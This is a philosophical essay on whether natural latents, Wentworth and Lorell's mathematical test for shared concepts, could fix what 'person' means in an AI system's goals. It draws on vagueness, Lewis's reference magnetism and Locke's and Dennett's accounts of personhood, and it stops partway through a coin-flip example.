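# Whether natural latents could fix the meaning of "person"

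## Vague words, persons and the goals given to AI systems

Persons have rights and are responsible for what they do, and most people think they owe more to a person than to a thing. But people disagree about what the everyday word "person" covers. This disagreement used to matter mainly to philosophers, doctors and courts, and it now matters to engineers too, because some companies that build AI systems state the systems' goals in ordinary language. If a company instructed a capable system to "protect the interests of all persons", that instruction would be part of the system's alignment target, which is whatever its designers intend it to pursue or respect.

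The instruction is clear in most cases, such as an adult, who is a person, or a paving stone, which is not. Nearly everyone would count a newborn as a person, although some definitions leave newborns out. People agree less about an embryo a few days old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry lists the question of when a fertilised egg develops into a person among those that are impossible to answer, along with the maximum height of a short man. Someone in a permanent coma is also a hard case, with a living human body but no prospect of thinking again. An uploaded mind would be hard to classify for the opposite reason. It would have no living human body, but would be a computer program that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to carry on that human's memories and character. Nobody has made one, but if someone did and ran two copies, it would also be unclear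 how many persons there were to protect.

The last case is the AI system itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was considering the idea that its AI might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". So the instruction may or may not cover the system that receives it.

### Borderline cases and candidate meanings

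A word is vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. *Vagueness* (Varzi, 2003) gives the example of "bald". Picasso clearly was bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but neither our concept of baldness nor our linguistic practice settles whether some men between them are bald, since neither specifies a number of hairs. In conversation, people disagree about borderline cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* entry mentions a man 180 centimetres tall, whom some will call tall and others will not.

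A precisification of a vague word is a sharp boundary that fits every case competent speakers are sure of. One precisification of "child" ends childhood on the twelfth birthday, and another ends it a day later. For "person", one precisification might start personhood at the first brain activity, and another at birth.

A company that dealt with the embryo by choosing a precisification of "person" and writing it into the target would be replacing the word, not finding out what it meant, though it may have good reasons to do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness points out that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Listeners will understand that he is taking a liberty for some special purpose. Likewise, a company could not change the literal meaning of "person" by stipulating a boundary, and its system would be protecting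 whatever the company had picked out.

A candidate meaning is any property that a word might stand for, given how people use it. Every precisification supplies one, but candidates can differ much more radically than by a day or so. *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis* (Sider 2001) describes two for our talk of persons who last through time, one on which a person goes wherever the body goes and one on which a person goes wherever the mental life goes. It also mentions an absurd candidate, on which the body decides in North America and the mind decides on some other continent. Because bodies and minds are almost never separated, this candidate sorts almost every actual case as the other two do. It seems wrong largely because it is arbitrary.

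### No fact, or a fact nobody knows

People may be unable to answer a question because they lack information or because there is nothing to find out. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness illustrates the first case with a boy who might or might not be obese, which nobody can tell by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index and then consult a weight-for-height chart, and each step may settle what the previous one left open. Detectives once had a similar problem when a suspect had an identical twin, until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints.

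A matter is indeterminate if no fact settles it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word in this sense in 1902, when he defined a vague proposition as one whose application is uncertain "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because the hearer is ignorant of something. For example, counting more carefully would not reveal the minimum number of grains in a heap.

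Some philosophers, the epistemicists, deny that vague words are ever indeterminate and hold that each has an exact boundary that we cannot locate. On this view, each of us stopped being a child on a particular day. Timothy Williamson, the best known of them, argues that the boundary depends on the usage of so many speakers that nobody can work it out, and he compares it to the weather months ahead. If he is right, the question about the embryo has a true answer that nobody will ever know. Most people find it hard to believe that "child" or "heap" has an exact boundary, and the argument about "person" is easier to follow if one grants that indeterminacy is possible.

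Even if indeterminacy is possible, a long deadlock is poor evidence that a particular question is indeterminate. Many physicists gave up asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate. Sider makes the same point about cosmology, where a deadlock among theorists would not persuade anyone that there is no fact about whether the universe will eventually collapse. So the long dispute about embryos does not prove that there is no answer.

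Doubt about whether something is a person tends to mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about whether the word applies. Whether a patient in a coma has any remaining experience is presumably a matter of fact, and a better scan might reveal it. Whether an AI system has experiences may also be a matter of fact, though one much harder to establish. But suppose we knew that the patient's body was alive, and that the patient had no experience and never would again. Two people could accept all of this and still disagree about whether the patient is a person. If anything about "person" is indeterminate, it is this remaining question. An AI system could not settle it by gathering more evidence, which raises the separate problem of what the system should then pursue.

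### Two ways for "person" to be unclear

John Locke gave "person" its most influential definition in 1694, in a chapter added to the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He wrote that a person is "a thinking intelligent Being, that has reason and reflection", and that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. He also called "person" a forensic term, one used to judge conduct. Because people use it to assign actions and their merit to agents, he held that it applies only to intelligent agents who can be governed by a law and can feel happiness and misery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* entry, the two parts of the account fit together because a being that can think of itself as lasting through time can plan with reward and punishment in view.

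Locke concluded that a person and a human being are different things. If a prince's soul, with all his memories, entered a cobbler's body, the result would be the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler. If Socrates awake shared no consciousness with Socrates asleep, it would be wrong to punish one for what the other had thought. Locke's definition also allows for persons who are not human, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity* state explicitly. But Locke admitted that in ordinary speech "the same person" and "the same man" stand for the same thing, so he was separating two ideas that most speakers had never needed to distinguish.

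Later writers have proposed a longer list of traits. Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood*, collected six. A person

- is rational;
- has states of mind, or at least is something to which others can usefully ascribe them;
- is the object of a certain attitude, that of being treated as a person;
- can return that attitude;
- can communicate in words;
- is conscious in some special way, which many writers identify with self-consciousness.

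Dennett argued that these six conditions build on one another. Rationality, states of mind and the attitude of others come together. A being needs all three to reciprocate, needs reciprocity to have language, and needs language to have the special kind of consciousness that moral personhood requires. He thought each condition necessary on some reading, but found it hard to say whether all six together are enough.

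There is a further choice about how a being must be related to such traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry reports that the most common answer requires a person to have special mental properties at the time in question. Roderick Chisholm asked only for the capacity to acquire them. David Wiggins asked for membership of a kind whose members typically have them when healthy and mature. And in daily life, as Dennett remarks, people mostly skip the traits and treat being human as the deciding mark. If one takes the mental properties to be Locke's reason and self-awareness, and applies each answer to the five cases, the results are these:

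| To be a person is to… | Newborn | Early embryo | Permanent coma | Uploaded mind | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| have reason and self-awareness now | No | No | No | Yes, if it thinks as the original did | Depends on its mental life |
| be capable of acquiring them | Yes | Yes, on a generous reading of "capable" | No | Yes, if it thinks as the original did | Depends on its mental life |
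| belong to a kind whose healthy, mature members have them | Yes | Yes, if it already belongs to the human kind | Yes | Unclear what its kind is | Unclear what its kind is |
| be a living human being | Yes | Depends on when a human being begins | Yes | No | No |

No two rows agree throughout, and even the newborn fails on one of them.

Some of the doubt in the table comes from a blurred boundary. For the embryo in the bottom row, everyone could agree that the question is about living human beings and still be unsure at what point in a gradual process one begins to exist. "Bald" is vague in the same way, since it has no sharp cutoff along a single scale.

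The uploaded mind poses a different problem, because "person" refers to several kinds of thing and the upload belongs to some of them and not to others. It could have as much reason and self-awareness as anybody without having a single living cell, so it would fit one kind perfectly and another not at all, rather than falling halfway between non-persons and persons. Dennett found a similar split within the idea of a thinking being. He distinguished a metaphysical notion of person (roughly, an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent) from a moral one (an agent who is accountable and has rights and responsibilities). When a court declares a man insane, people stop holding him accountable and deny him most of his rights, but they still deal with him much as they deal with any other person.

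"Person" resembles an ambiguous word such as "child", an example in the encyclopedia's entry on vagueness. A man of forty is somebody's child in the sense of offspring, but not in the sense of immature offspring. A speaker who says "child" can explain which sense he meant. Someone who says "person" may find that nothing he has ever said decides between the body and the mind, because he has never met a case in which the two were separated. Sider argues, on certain assumptions about how things last through time, that there is no fact about which of the two we mean, and he notes that this indeterminacy is "not exactly vagueness or ambiguity".

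The same word can have a vague boundary and more than one kind of thing it might refer to. Self-awareness comes in degrees, so a philosopher who made it the whole basis of personhood would still have to say whether toddlers are persons. The two problems need different solutions, because deciding whether "person" refers to bodies or minds doesn't settle where the cut-off goes, or vice versa.

### Why the word matters in an alignment target

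Vague words do little harm while unusual cases are rare. Dennett observes that human beings are the only persons we now recognise, and that we recognise almost all of them as persons. The rival kinds therefore have nearly the same members. Digital minds would end this overlap. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that many of our moral intuitions and practices rest on assumptions about human nature that may not hold for such minds.

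Designers meanwhile rely on ordinary concepts. Anthropic explains in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out its intentions for its models and is written mainly for Claude, that it uses terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text Claude was trained on. That expectation is reasonable for clear cases, but for uploads and AI systems there may be no single human concept to draw on.

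Designers also cannot easily leave the matter for the system to work out. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* discusses whose views or interests should count, a question earlier writers call standing. His example is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent system should do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had longer to think. The standard version extrapolates only the wishes of presently existing humans. Its defenders can argue that if humans, on reflection, would care about animals and digital minds, the system will care about them too. Moret answers that a system that extrapolated only the wishes of the chief executive of the laboratory that built it might also treat everyone else well, if the executive was decent on reflection, but hardly anyone would accept that arrangement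 when a wider one was available. He would extend standing to all sentient beings.

Moret's comparison is persuasive about how much depends on who has standing, but it does not remove the difficulty about words. Embryos are a borderline case of "presently existing humans", and it is unclear whether the phrase covers the upload of a living woman. "Sentient beings" needs a boundary too. A designer who changes the word still needs one that specifies who counts.

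David Lewis held that what a word means depends partly on which of its candidate meanings are natural, in the sense that they mark real divisions among things rather than arbitrary groupings. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment, have given a mathematical test, the natural latent, for concepts that different minds can share. If their test measured the naturalness that Lewis needed, facts about the world could favour one meaning of "person" even where usage favours none. No published work appears to make that argument in full, so the steps that connect the two ideas still need a defence. The argument would also have to show both where along a gradual process a person begins and which of several kinds of thing the word refers to.

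## How use and naturalness together fix what a word means

Most people would say that "gold" means gold because speakers use it that way. Speakers apply the word to gold, believe certain things about gold and intend to keep using the word the same way. Lewis agreed that use matters, but he came to think, because of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that it could not be the whole explanation. Lewis (1984) restated the argument in *Putnam's Paradox*, warning that he was not sure how well he understood Putnam.

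### Putnam's argument that use leaves too much open

Suppose a detective decides that one man committed a series of murders and names him "Jack the Ripper". The name refers to whoever fits the detective's description, if anybody does. New words can enter a language this way, one at a time or in small families, but only because the older words in their descriptions already mean something. Lewis asks what would happen if all our words got their meaning together this way. The correct interpretation of the language would then be the one that makes everything we believe true, or as nearly true as possible. Lewis calls this view global descriptivism.

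Such interpretations are too easy to find. Suppose a world contains only a cat, a stone and a star, and some speakers believe just three things about it: there is exactly one cat, no cat shines, and something shines. On the obvious interpretation, "cat" applies to the cat and "shines" to the star. But all three beliefs are also true if "cat" applies to the stone and "shines" to the cat. The stone would then be the only "cat", it would not "shine", and the cat would. Global descriptivism therefore gives no reason to reject this interpretation.

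The trick works for theories of any size. If a theory is consistent, some arrangement of things would make it true, and any large enough collection of things can stand in for the things in that arrangement. So any world with enough things in it makes any consistent theory true. The mathematician Max Newman anticipated this argument in 1928, in a paper about Bertrand Russell.

Looking at the circumstances in which people utter whole sentences, and not only at which sentences they believe, does not help fix what their words refer to, as Williams explains in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2011). We can swap objects for one another and reinterpret names and predicates to match, so that "Bruce" stands for whatever replaces Bruce, and "cat" applies to whatever replaces a cat. The two changes cancel out, so "Bruce is a cat" is true in exactly the same circumstances as before. Williams notes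 that on one of the interpretations this leaves open, "that puffin" picks out a small furry creature in orbit around Alpha Centauri.

Putnam concluded that a theory that passed every possible test could not be false, since some interpretation would always make it true. Lewis found this impossible to believe, and inferred that something besides our beliefs must limit which interpretations are correct.

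Putnam objected that the proposal that words refer to the things that cause people to use them is "just more theory", another sentence to interpret, and that we can reinterpret "cause" as easily as "cat". Lewis answered that the proposal requires words to actually stand in that relation to things, which takes more than an interpretation that makes the sentence about causes true. If causes do limit reference, they limit it whether or not anybody has described them correctly. Lewis admitted that a sceptic could keep asking how the words of each new answer got their meaning and so never lose the debate, but he thought that winning a debate was different from being right.

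### Lewis's answer: some candidates are more eligible

Lewis looked for the missing limit in the things that words refer to, not in causes, because he believed that causes matter to reference only when speakers have them in mind. G. H. Merrill, who was not a realist himself, had suggested in 1980 that a realist should answer Putnam this way. Most of the classes into which things could be sorted are arbitrary collections, and only a minority have boundaries that follow objective similarities and differences. On Merrill's proposal, words can refer only to that minority.

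Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) illustrates the idea with "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. An interpretation that assigns grue to one of our words is in that respect worse than one that assigns blue. The same goes for particular objects. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of air and other matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is much easier to refer to, because the density of matter and the mixture of chemical elements change abruptly at his boundary but not at the chunk's.

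Merrill treated eligibility as all or nothing. Lewis made it a matter of degree, because languages have many words for things that are far from perfectly natural. He ranked silver things above metal things, followed by green things and then grue things, with countless wholly miscellaneous classes further down. A word can still mean an unnatural property if people's use of the word supports that meaning strongly enough, as with "grue", which means grue because Goodman defined it that way.

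On Lewis's account, the correct interpretation best balances making people's beliefs true with giving their words eligible things to stand for. A single word, on this account, means the candidate that best combines eligibility with fit to the word's use.

### Gold, fool's gold and the weights

Chalmers's *Twentieth Excursus* discusses the standard example, in which "gold" refers to the chemical element and not to a wider class that includes fool's gold (iron pyrites). If prospectors regularly called pyrites "gold", the wider class would fit their use better. We would still say they were mistaken, which suggests that naturalness can outweigh some misuse. Chalmers reports that Sider and other defenders of reference magnetism often say that naturalness can "trump" fit.

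How far naturalness can outweigh use depends on how much each factor counts. Suppose prospectors make a hundred judgements, sixty of the form "this is gold" and forty of the form "this is not gold", and twenty of the sixty are about pyrites. If "gold" means the element, eighty of the judgements are true. If it means the wider class that includes pyrites, all hundred are true. If it means anything that has mass, which is as natural as a property can be, the sixty positive judgements are true and the forty negative ones are false. In the table below, fit is the share of true judgements, the figures for naturalness are invented, and each total is a weighted average of the two.

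| Candidate meaning of "gold" | Fit | Naturalness | Total if fit counts for 20% | Total if fit counts for 50% | Total if fit counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The element gold | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | **0.85** | 0.82 |
| Gold or fool's gold | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.65 | **0.86** |
| Anything that has mass | 0.60 | 1.00 | **0.92** | 0.80 | 0.68 |

If fit and naturalness count equally, "gold" means the element, and the prospectors were wrong twenty times. If fit counts for 80 per cent, "gold" also covers pyrites, so they were never wrong. If fit counts for only 20 per cent, "gold" means anything with mass, which is absurd. On these figures, "gold" means the element only if the weight on fit is between a third and three quarters.

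Lewis did not say what the weights are. He wrote that the "terms of trade are vague", and he thought a sensible realist would accept the resulting moderate indeterminacy. So if every weight on fit between 60 and 90 per cent were equally acceptable, it would be indeterminate whether these prospectors' word covered pyrites.

In one real case, physicists before the twentieth century used "mass" in a way that fitted both rest mass and the total of rest mass and kinetic energy equally well. The philosopher Hartry Field concluded that the word had been indeterminate between the two, and Lewis cites the case as an example of two candidates with little to choose between them. Williams is inclined to think that Newton meant rest mass all along, because it is the more interesting quantity for physics. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, treats simultaneity the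 same way. People used to believe that it was absolute, and we say that they were wrong about simultaneity, not right about something more complicated. He adds that the folk conception of justice may be a similar case, with deep tensions in people's beliefs about it. Sider likewise asks whether the bodily or the mental candidate for "person" is natural enough to break a tie.

### Measuring naturalness by length of definition

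Lewis had a way to replace invented figures for naturalness with real ones. He thought that fundamental physics was discovering the perfectly natural properties, such as mass, charge and the colour and flavour of quarks, and that any other property is natural to the extent that it has a short definition in terms of these. Williams suggests a simple version that counts each "and", "or" and "not" in the shortest definition. If positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are perfectly natural, the property of having both gets a score of 1, because its definition uses one "and". A higher score means a less natural property. To compare whole interpretations of a language, one can add up the scores for all its words under each.

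This measure depends on the properties one starts from. If green, blue and being observed before the date are basic, green scores 0 and grue scores 4, since grue's definition contains two uses of "and", one "or" and one "not". But someone could start with grue and "bleen" instead of green and blue, where bleen covers blue things observed before the date and green things not observed before it. Grue would then score 0 and green would score 4. Counting connectives therefore cannot show that green is more natural than grue unless something else has already picked out the right starting list, and Lewis relied on physics to do that.

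Lewis knew that people had words for cats, books and stars long before they had any for quarks. He explained this by saying that the best interpretation can give up some naturalness for a better fit with use. On his view, long chains of definition connect cats and pencils to physics, and really arbitrary classes would need much longer ones. Williams doubts that such definitions exist, and says he has no idea what a microphysical definition of shoes, string or sealing wax would look like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* entry reports a related worry of Sider's, that many ordinary properties have only infinitely long definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones, which would make them all equally natural.

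"Person" has the same problem. Nobody can define either the bodily candidate or the mental one in terms of mass and charge. If neither has a finite definition, they tie on this measure. Sider's candidate, which uses the bodily criterion in North America and the mental one elsewhere, would tie with both, so the measure would not exclude even a candidate that everybody rejects.

### Three ways to repair the measure

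One of the three repairs Williams examines, macronaturalism, adds the properties of geology, biology and other sciences to the perfectly natural ones. There is some reason to include them, since those sciences also find laws, causes and objective similarities. But it is hard to know where to stop. If biological properties qualify, then beliefs and desires might too, or even the relation of reference that the theory was supposed to explain. The repair would also leave artefacts such as shoes without definitions. Adding biology would give the bodily candidate for "person" a short definition, and adding psychology would do the same for the mental one, so each side might get the answer it wanted by choosing which sciences to add.

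Comparative naturalism treats "more natural than" as a basic relation that needs no definition. We seem able to judge that green is more natural than grue, and that biological kinds are more natural than kinds of artefact, without defining any of them. But it is hard to turn comparisons of properties into a ranking of whole interpretations. Take three interpretations, A, B and C, of a language with three predicates, "rock", "tree" and "human". Suppose that, from most to least natural, they rank A, B, C for what they assign to "rock", B, C, A for "tree" and C, A, B for "human". Then A beats B on two words out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so none of them wins overall. If naturalness came in amounts we could add, the totals might settle which interpretation is best, but an ordering gives us no amounts to add.

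On the last proposal, parochial eligibility, naturalness no longer matters. One still measures the length of definitions, but in a language that the interpreter already has, such as English, and not in the language of physics. "Shoe" then needs no definition at all. Williams lists several objections:

- English words such as "refers" would be part of the starting list, so the theory would explain reference partly in terms of itself.
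- If French speakers apply "vert" to a range of colours slightly bluer than green, it should mean that range, but a measure based on English would pull it towards green.
- Creatures in an environment for which English has no words could presumably still refer to what is around them.
- The choice of English over Mandarin is arbitrary.

He thinks one could refine the proposal to avoid several of these objections, but it would still be arbitrary. In his view, this is fatal if reference explains anything, because a definition of reference could not then rest on a list of English words. If reference explains nothing, such a list may be good enough. His 2010 paper argues that some theories of this form are credible.

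Even a credible parochial theory would not help much with "person". Williams points out that English has only the one word "mass", so with a measure based on English we could learn only that "mass" means mass. Likewise, we would learn only that "person" means person. Two interpreters with different basic concepts, such as a human and an AI system, could also apply the same rule to the same speakers and get different answers. An independent reason to prefer one candidate has to come from a measure that does not start from anyone's concepts.

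### How far naturalness may override speakers

Even a measure of naturalness would leave open how often naturalness should outweigh use. Philosophers once commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a man looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, and so comes to believe, correctly, that it is three o'clock. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, yet most people deny that he knows the time. In *What Good are Counterexamples?* (2003), Brian Weatherson argued that "knowledge" might still mean justified true belief, because that definition is simple and fits nearly everything else we say about knowledge. Definitions that respect intuitions about such cases tend to be complicated and disjunctive.

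In the gold example, prospectors who learn some chemistry will probably withdraw what they said about the pyrites. But people who hear about the stopped clock usually know all the relevant facts, and they still refuse to call the man's belief knowledge. So if Weatherson is right, naturalness can overrule judgements that no further information about the case would correct.

Chalmers thinks this goes too far. He distinguishes speakers' first opinions from the judgements they would make if they had the relevant facts and thought carefully. In every convincing example, he argues, naturalness outweighs only the first opinions. Speakers who knew the chemistry judged for themselves that "gold" meant the element. If naturalness could also outweigh careful and informed judgements, the consequences would be bizarre. He mentions an extreme case, which he attributes to John Hawthorne, in which "Europe"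 refers to a rectangular area because rectangles are simpler than the region on our maps, so most of our beliefs about Europe's borders are false.

But if naturalness never outweighs informed judgement, it may affect what words refer to only because speakers intend some words to stand for something natural. By "gold", for example, they may mean roughly "the natural kind of stuff that looks and behaves like this". Chalmers calls this weak reference magnetism. In support, he notes that naturalness seems to matter a great deal to what "mass" refers to, less to "weight" and less still to "Canberra", and that speakers' attitudes to these words differ in the same way. An outside force acting uniformly on all words would not obviously produce that pattern.

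A defender of Weatherson could reply that people who had also learned the right theory of meaning would stop trusting their intuitions about the stopped clock. Chalmers considers a reply of this kind and finds it almost as unattractive, because a few philosophers would then know the shape of Europe and everyone else would be wrong about it. His objection is persuasive for "Europe", where nobody has reason to expect a simple shape, but weaker for "knowledge", because many people expect knowledge to be one thing with a short definition.

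### Whether Lewis's theory needs naturalness

In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Schwarz (2006) argues that Lewis himself did not believe in reference magnets. Lewis seems to endorse them in three places, one of them a footnote. But his settled theory of language, developed since the 1960s, starts from conventions about when to utter whole sentences. For example, people say "it's raining" when it is raining, and everyone knows that they try to. The theory assigns meanings to single words only to help explain which sentences are true in which circumstances, and any assignment that does so is acceptable.

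Schwarz finds two uses for naturalness in this theory. It settles the meaning of sentences too long for anyone to use, for which there are no conventions. It also rules out strange interpretations of people's thoughts. When Mary orders mushroom soup, one could suppose that she wants soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking, and with enough ingenuity make this fit everything she does. Lewis excludes this interpretation because the desire is too unnatural. Schwarz replies that we can exclude it just by knowing that people do not generally have such desires. He does not think that dropping naturalness would leave much indeterminacy, or that what remained would matter.

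Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, instead reads Lewis's account of thought as a version of global descriptivism. *Putnam's Paradox* partly supports both readings. Lewis says there that it would be better to begin with thoughts and go on to language, but he adds that this would "relocate, rather than avoid, the problem". The encyclopedia's entry on natural properties describes the balance of use and eligibility as a toy version of Lewis's theory, but notes that his fuller theory probably yields many of the same results, including widespread indeterminacy where no candidate is much more natural than the others. A defender of the balancing rule can therefore accept much of Schwarz's history and still keep the rule as an approximation.

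Schwarz objects to magnetism itself, whether or not Lewis believed in it. He imagines introducing a word, "poiu", for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Being a member of the administration is a far more natural property than that combination, so if naturalness counted for enough, "poiu" would mean only members of the administration, and nobody would know. Schwarz thinks words cannot have secret meanings that differ from how speakers use and understand them. Like Chalmers, he would rather say that speakers sometimes intend a word to cover a natural class. If people used "fish" for whatever shared the biology of typical fish, they knew they were doing so, and they do not use "bachelor" or "French" that way. He adds that "natural" may mean chemically similar in one case and biologically or sociologically similar in another. For "person", we would have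 to ask what kind of similarity speakers care about, if any.

Defenders can make a more modest claim. The encyclopedia describes a proposal by Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne that natural properties are merely easier to refer to, meaning that beings refer to them in a larger share of the ways the world could go under the laws of nature. For example, if there are intelligent beings on other planets, they are much more likely to have a word for triangles than for figures with three to five sides and no side more than one and a half times as long as any other. The proposal does not require a theory of how words get their meaning. But it only describes what usually happens, so it would not by itself settle what "person" means in a particular language.

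Chalmers suggests that naturalness could play a more useful role here, by settling cases that speakers' dispositions leave open, without ever overruling a careful judgement. He calls this intermediate reference magnetism. For example, a child who has only ever added small numbers has done nothing that distinguishes addition from "quaddition", an operation Saul Kripke invented that gives the same answers as addition up to a certain point and 5 after that. Chalmers suggests that naturalness might explain why the child means addition.

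The argument about "person" needs naturalness only to choose between meanings that fit people's use of the word equally well. If people have no settled disposition to call an upload a person or to deny that it is one, choosing the more natural meaning would not contradict anything they think. The choice would require a measure of naturalness that can rank bodily and mental kinds without defining them in terms of quarks or starting from a list that already favours one of them.

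## What a natural latent is and how it could measure naturalness

Children usually learn what "dog" means from a few examples, and children who learn from different dogs usually end up with the same concept. John Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis would explain this. It holds that many different minds in the same world converge on roughly the same concepts, because the world makes some ways of summarising it much more useful than others. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, separate this from a second claim, the redundant information hypothesis, which is one mathematical description of those concepts. Someone could accept the first claim and still think the mathematical description is wrong.

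*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) treats children's quick learning as evidence that concepts converge. If a child can learn a word from a handful of examples, the child must have ruled out nearly all of its possible meanings before hearing it. The paper also mentions that researchers have found what look like human concepts inside neural networks, and that different networks seem to represent things in similar ways. All of this is weak evidence about minds in general, because children have similar brains and today's networks learn largely from things people have written and photographed. It also doesn't guarantee that any particular concept is shared. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when one mind could be sure that its concept was available to another.

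### Two agents and two postcards

Wentworth and Lorell face a problem they associate with the philosopher W. V. Quine. Two models can make exactly the same predictions about the world but have completely different internal workings. Wentworth and Lorell therefore imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on how likely every combination of observations is but may explain the observations differently. The parts of the world that both agents predict are the observables, X1 and X2. Whatever an agent uses to explain them is a latent variable, written Λ (lambda).

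Suppose a printer tosses a fair coin to choose between a picture of a boat and a picture of a castle, and prints the chosen picture on two postcards. He then adds a random digit from 0 to 9 to each card, drawn separately. The finished cards are X1 and X2. Alice might explain them by the chosen picture. Bob might instead use everything on the first card, including its digit, to predict the second. Alice and Bob would agree on the probability of every pair of cards.

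A latent satisfies mediation if the observables are independent of each other once the latent is known:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)

Before Alice sees anything, she thinks the second card is as likely to have a castle as a boat. If she then sees a boat on the first card, she becomes certain there is a boat on the second. But if she already knew that the printer had chosen the boat, seeing the first card would not help her predict the second, because the digits are unrelated. So the picture mediates between the cards.

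Mediation can also hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure how far it is from holding exactly with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For two observables, this equals the number of bits of information that one still provides about the other when the latent is known. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

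The other condition, redundancy, requires that either observable is enough by itself to work out the latent:

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

Here f1 and f2 are rules for calculating the latent from each observable. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a photograph of a bicycle, where any small patch of the bicycle's frame is enough to identify its colour. Redundancy holds to within an error ε if the uncertainty left about the latent after looking at either observable alone, H(Λ | X1) or H(Λ | X2), is at most ε bits.

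A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The table gives the errors, in bits, for four possible latents over the postcards. For redundancy, it gives the larger of the two errors.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 0 | 0 |
| The whole first card | 0 | 3.3 |
| The first card's digit | 1 | 3.3 |
| Nothing at all | 1 | 0 |

The whole first card mediates, since someone who has memorised it can learn nothing more by looking at it again. But nobody can work out its digit from the second card. "Nothing at all" is a variable with only one possible value, so anyone can work it out from anything, but it explains nothing. Only the picture passes both tests.

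### Why two natural latents must match

According to the main theorem, any latent Λ that mediates between the observables determines any latent Λ′ that is redundant over them. To explain this, Wentworth and Lorell picture information as having to pass through the mediator to get from one observable to the other. Any information that both observables contain must then have passed through the mediator, so someone who knows the mediator also knows that information.

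The exact case also has a short proof. For any fixed value of Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so the value of Λ′ calculated from X1 is independent of the value calculated from X2. Yet the two calculations always agree. Let p be the probability that each calculation gives a particular answer, say "boat". The probability that both give "boat" is p because they always agree, and p × p because they are independent. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so "boat" is either certain or impossible. The same is true of every other answer, so someone who knows Λ knows Λ′.

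When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains is limited:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ mediation error + H(Λ′ | X1) + H(Λ′ | X2)

Suppose someone knows Λ but not Λ′, and looks at X1 to learn more. Their remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is at most H(Λ′ | X1). The uncertainty that X1 removes is at most the information it gives them about X2 (the mediation error) plus the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given X2. If neither redundancy error is more than ε, their initial uncertainty about Λ′ is at most the mediation error plus 2ε, which is the bound that Wentworth and Lorell give.

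Suppose Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same observables. Alice's mediates and Bob's is redundant, so hers determines his. By the same reasoning, his determines hers. The two may look different, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but they carry the same information. If they are only approximately natural, each leaves limited uncertainty about the other.

An earlier online version, also called *Natural Latents*, used a weaker form of redundancy, requiring only that the observables give the same information about the latent. According to its later addendum, natural latents in this sense "aren't quite unique", because each may include noise unrelated to the observables. For example, the picture combined with the roll of a die in another room would qualify. Neither card gives any information about the die, so both give the same information about the combination.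 The 2025 definition excludes this latent, because nobody can work out the roll from a card.

A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, since it determines every other one. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these facts might explain why minds converge. A system with limited memory that must predict one thing from another should tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary, and a system that cannot rely on any single input should tend to track whatever it could recover from several. They offer this as an intuition and have not proved it for any real learning system.

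They do prove a theorem about translation. Suppose Alice knows that Bob agrees with her about the observables and that his latent mediates between them, but knows nothing else about his model. She can be sure that her latent is a function of his if, and only if, hers is natural. The "if" half follows from the main theorem. The "only if" half holds because each whole postcard mediates between the two, so Bob's latent might be either card. Alice therefore needs a latent that she could work out from each card alone, which is what redundancy requires.

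### Coin flips and gases

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the size of the errors in an example about a biased coin. Carol thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which amounts to noting which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables. The coin's bias mediates between them exactly, since the flips are independent once the bias is known. The median is almost redundant, because the two batches nearly always have the same median.

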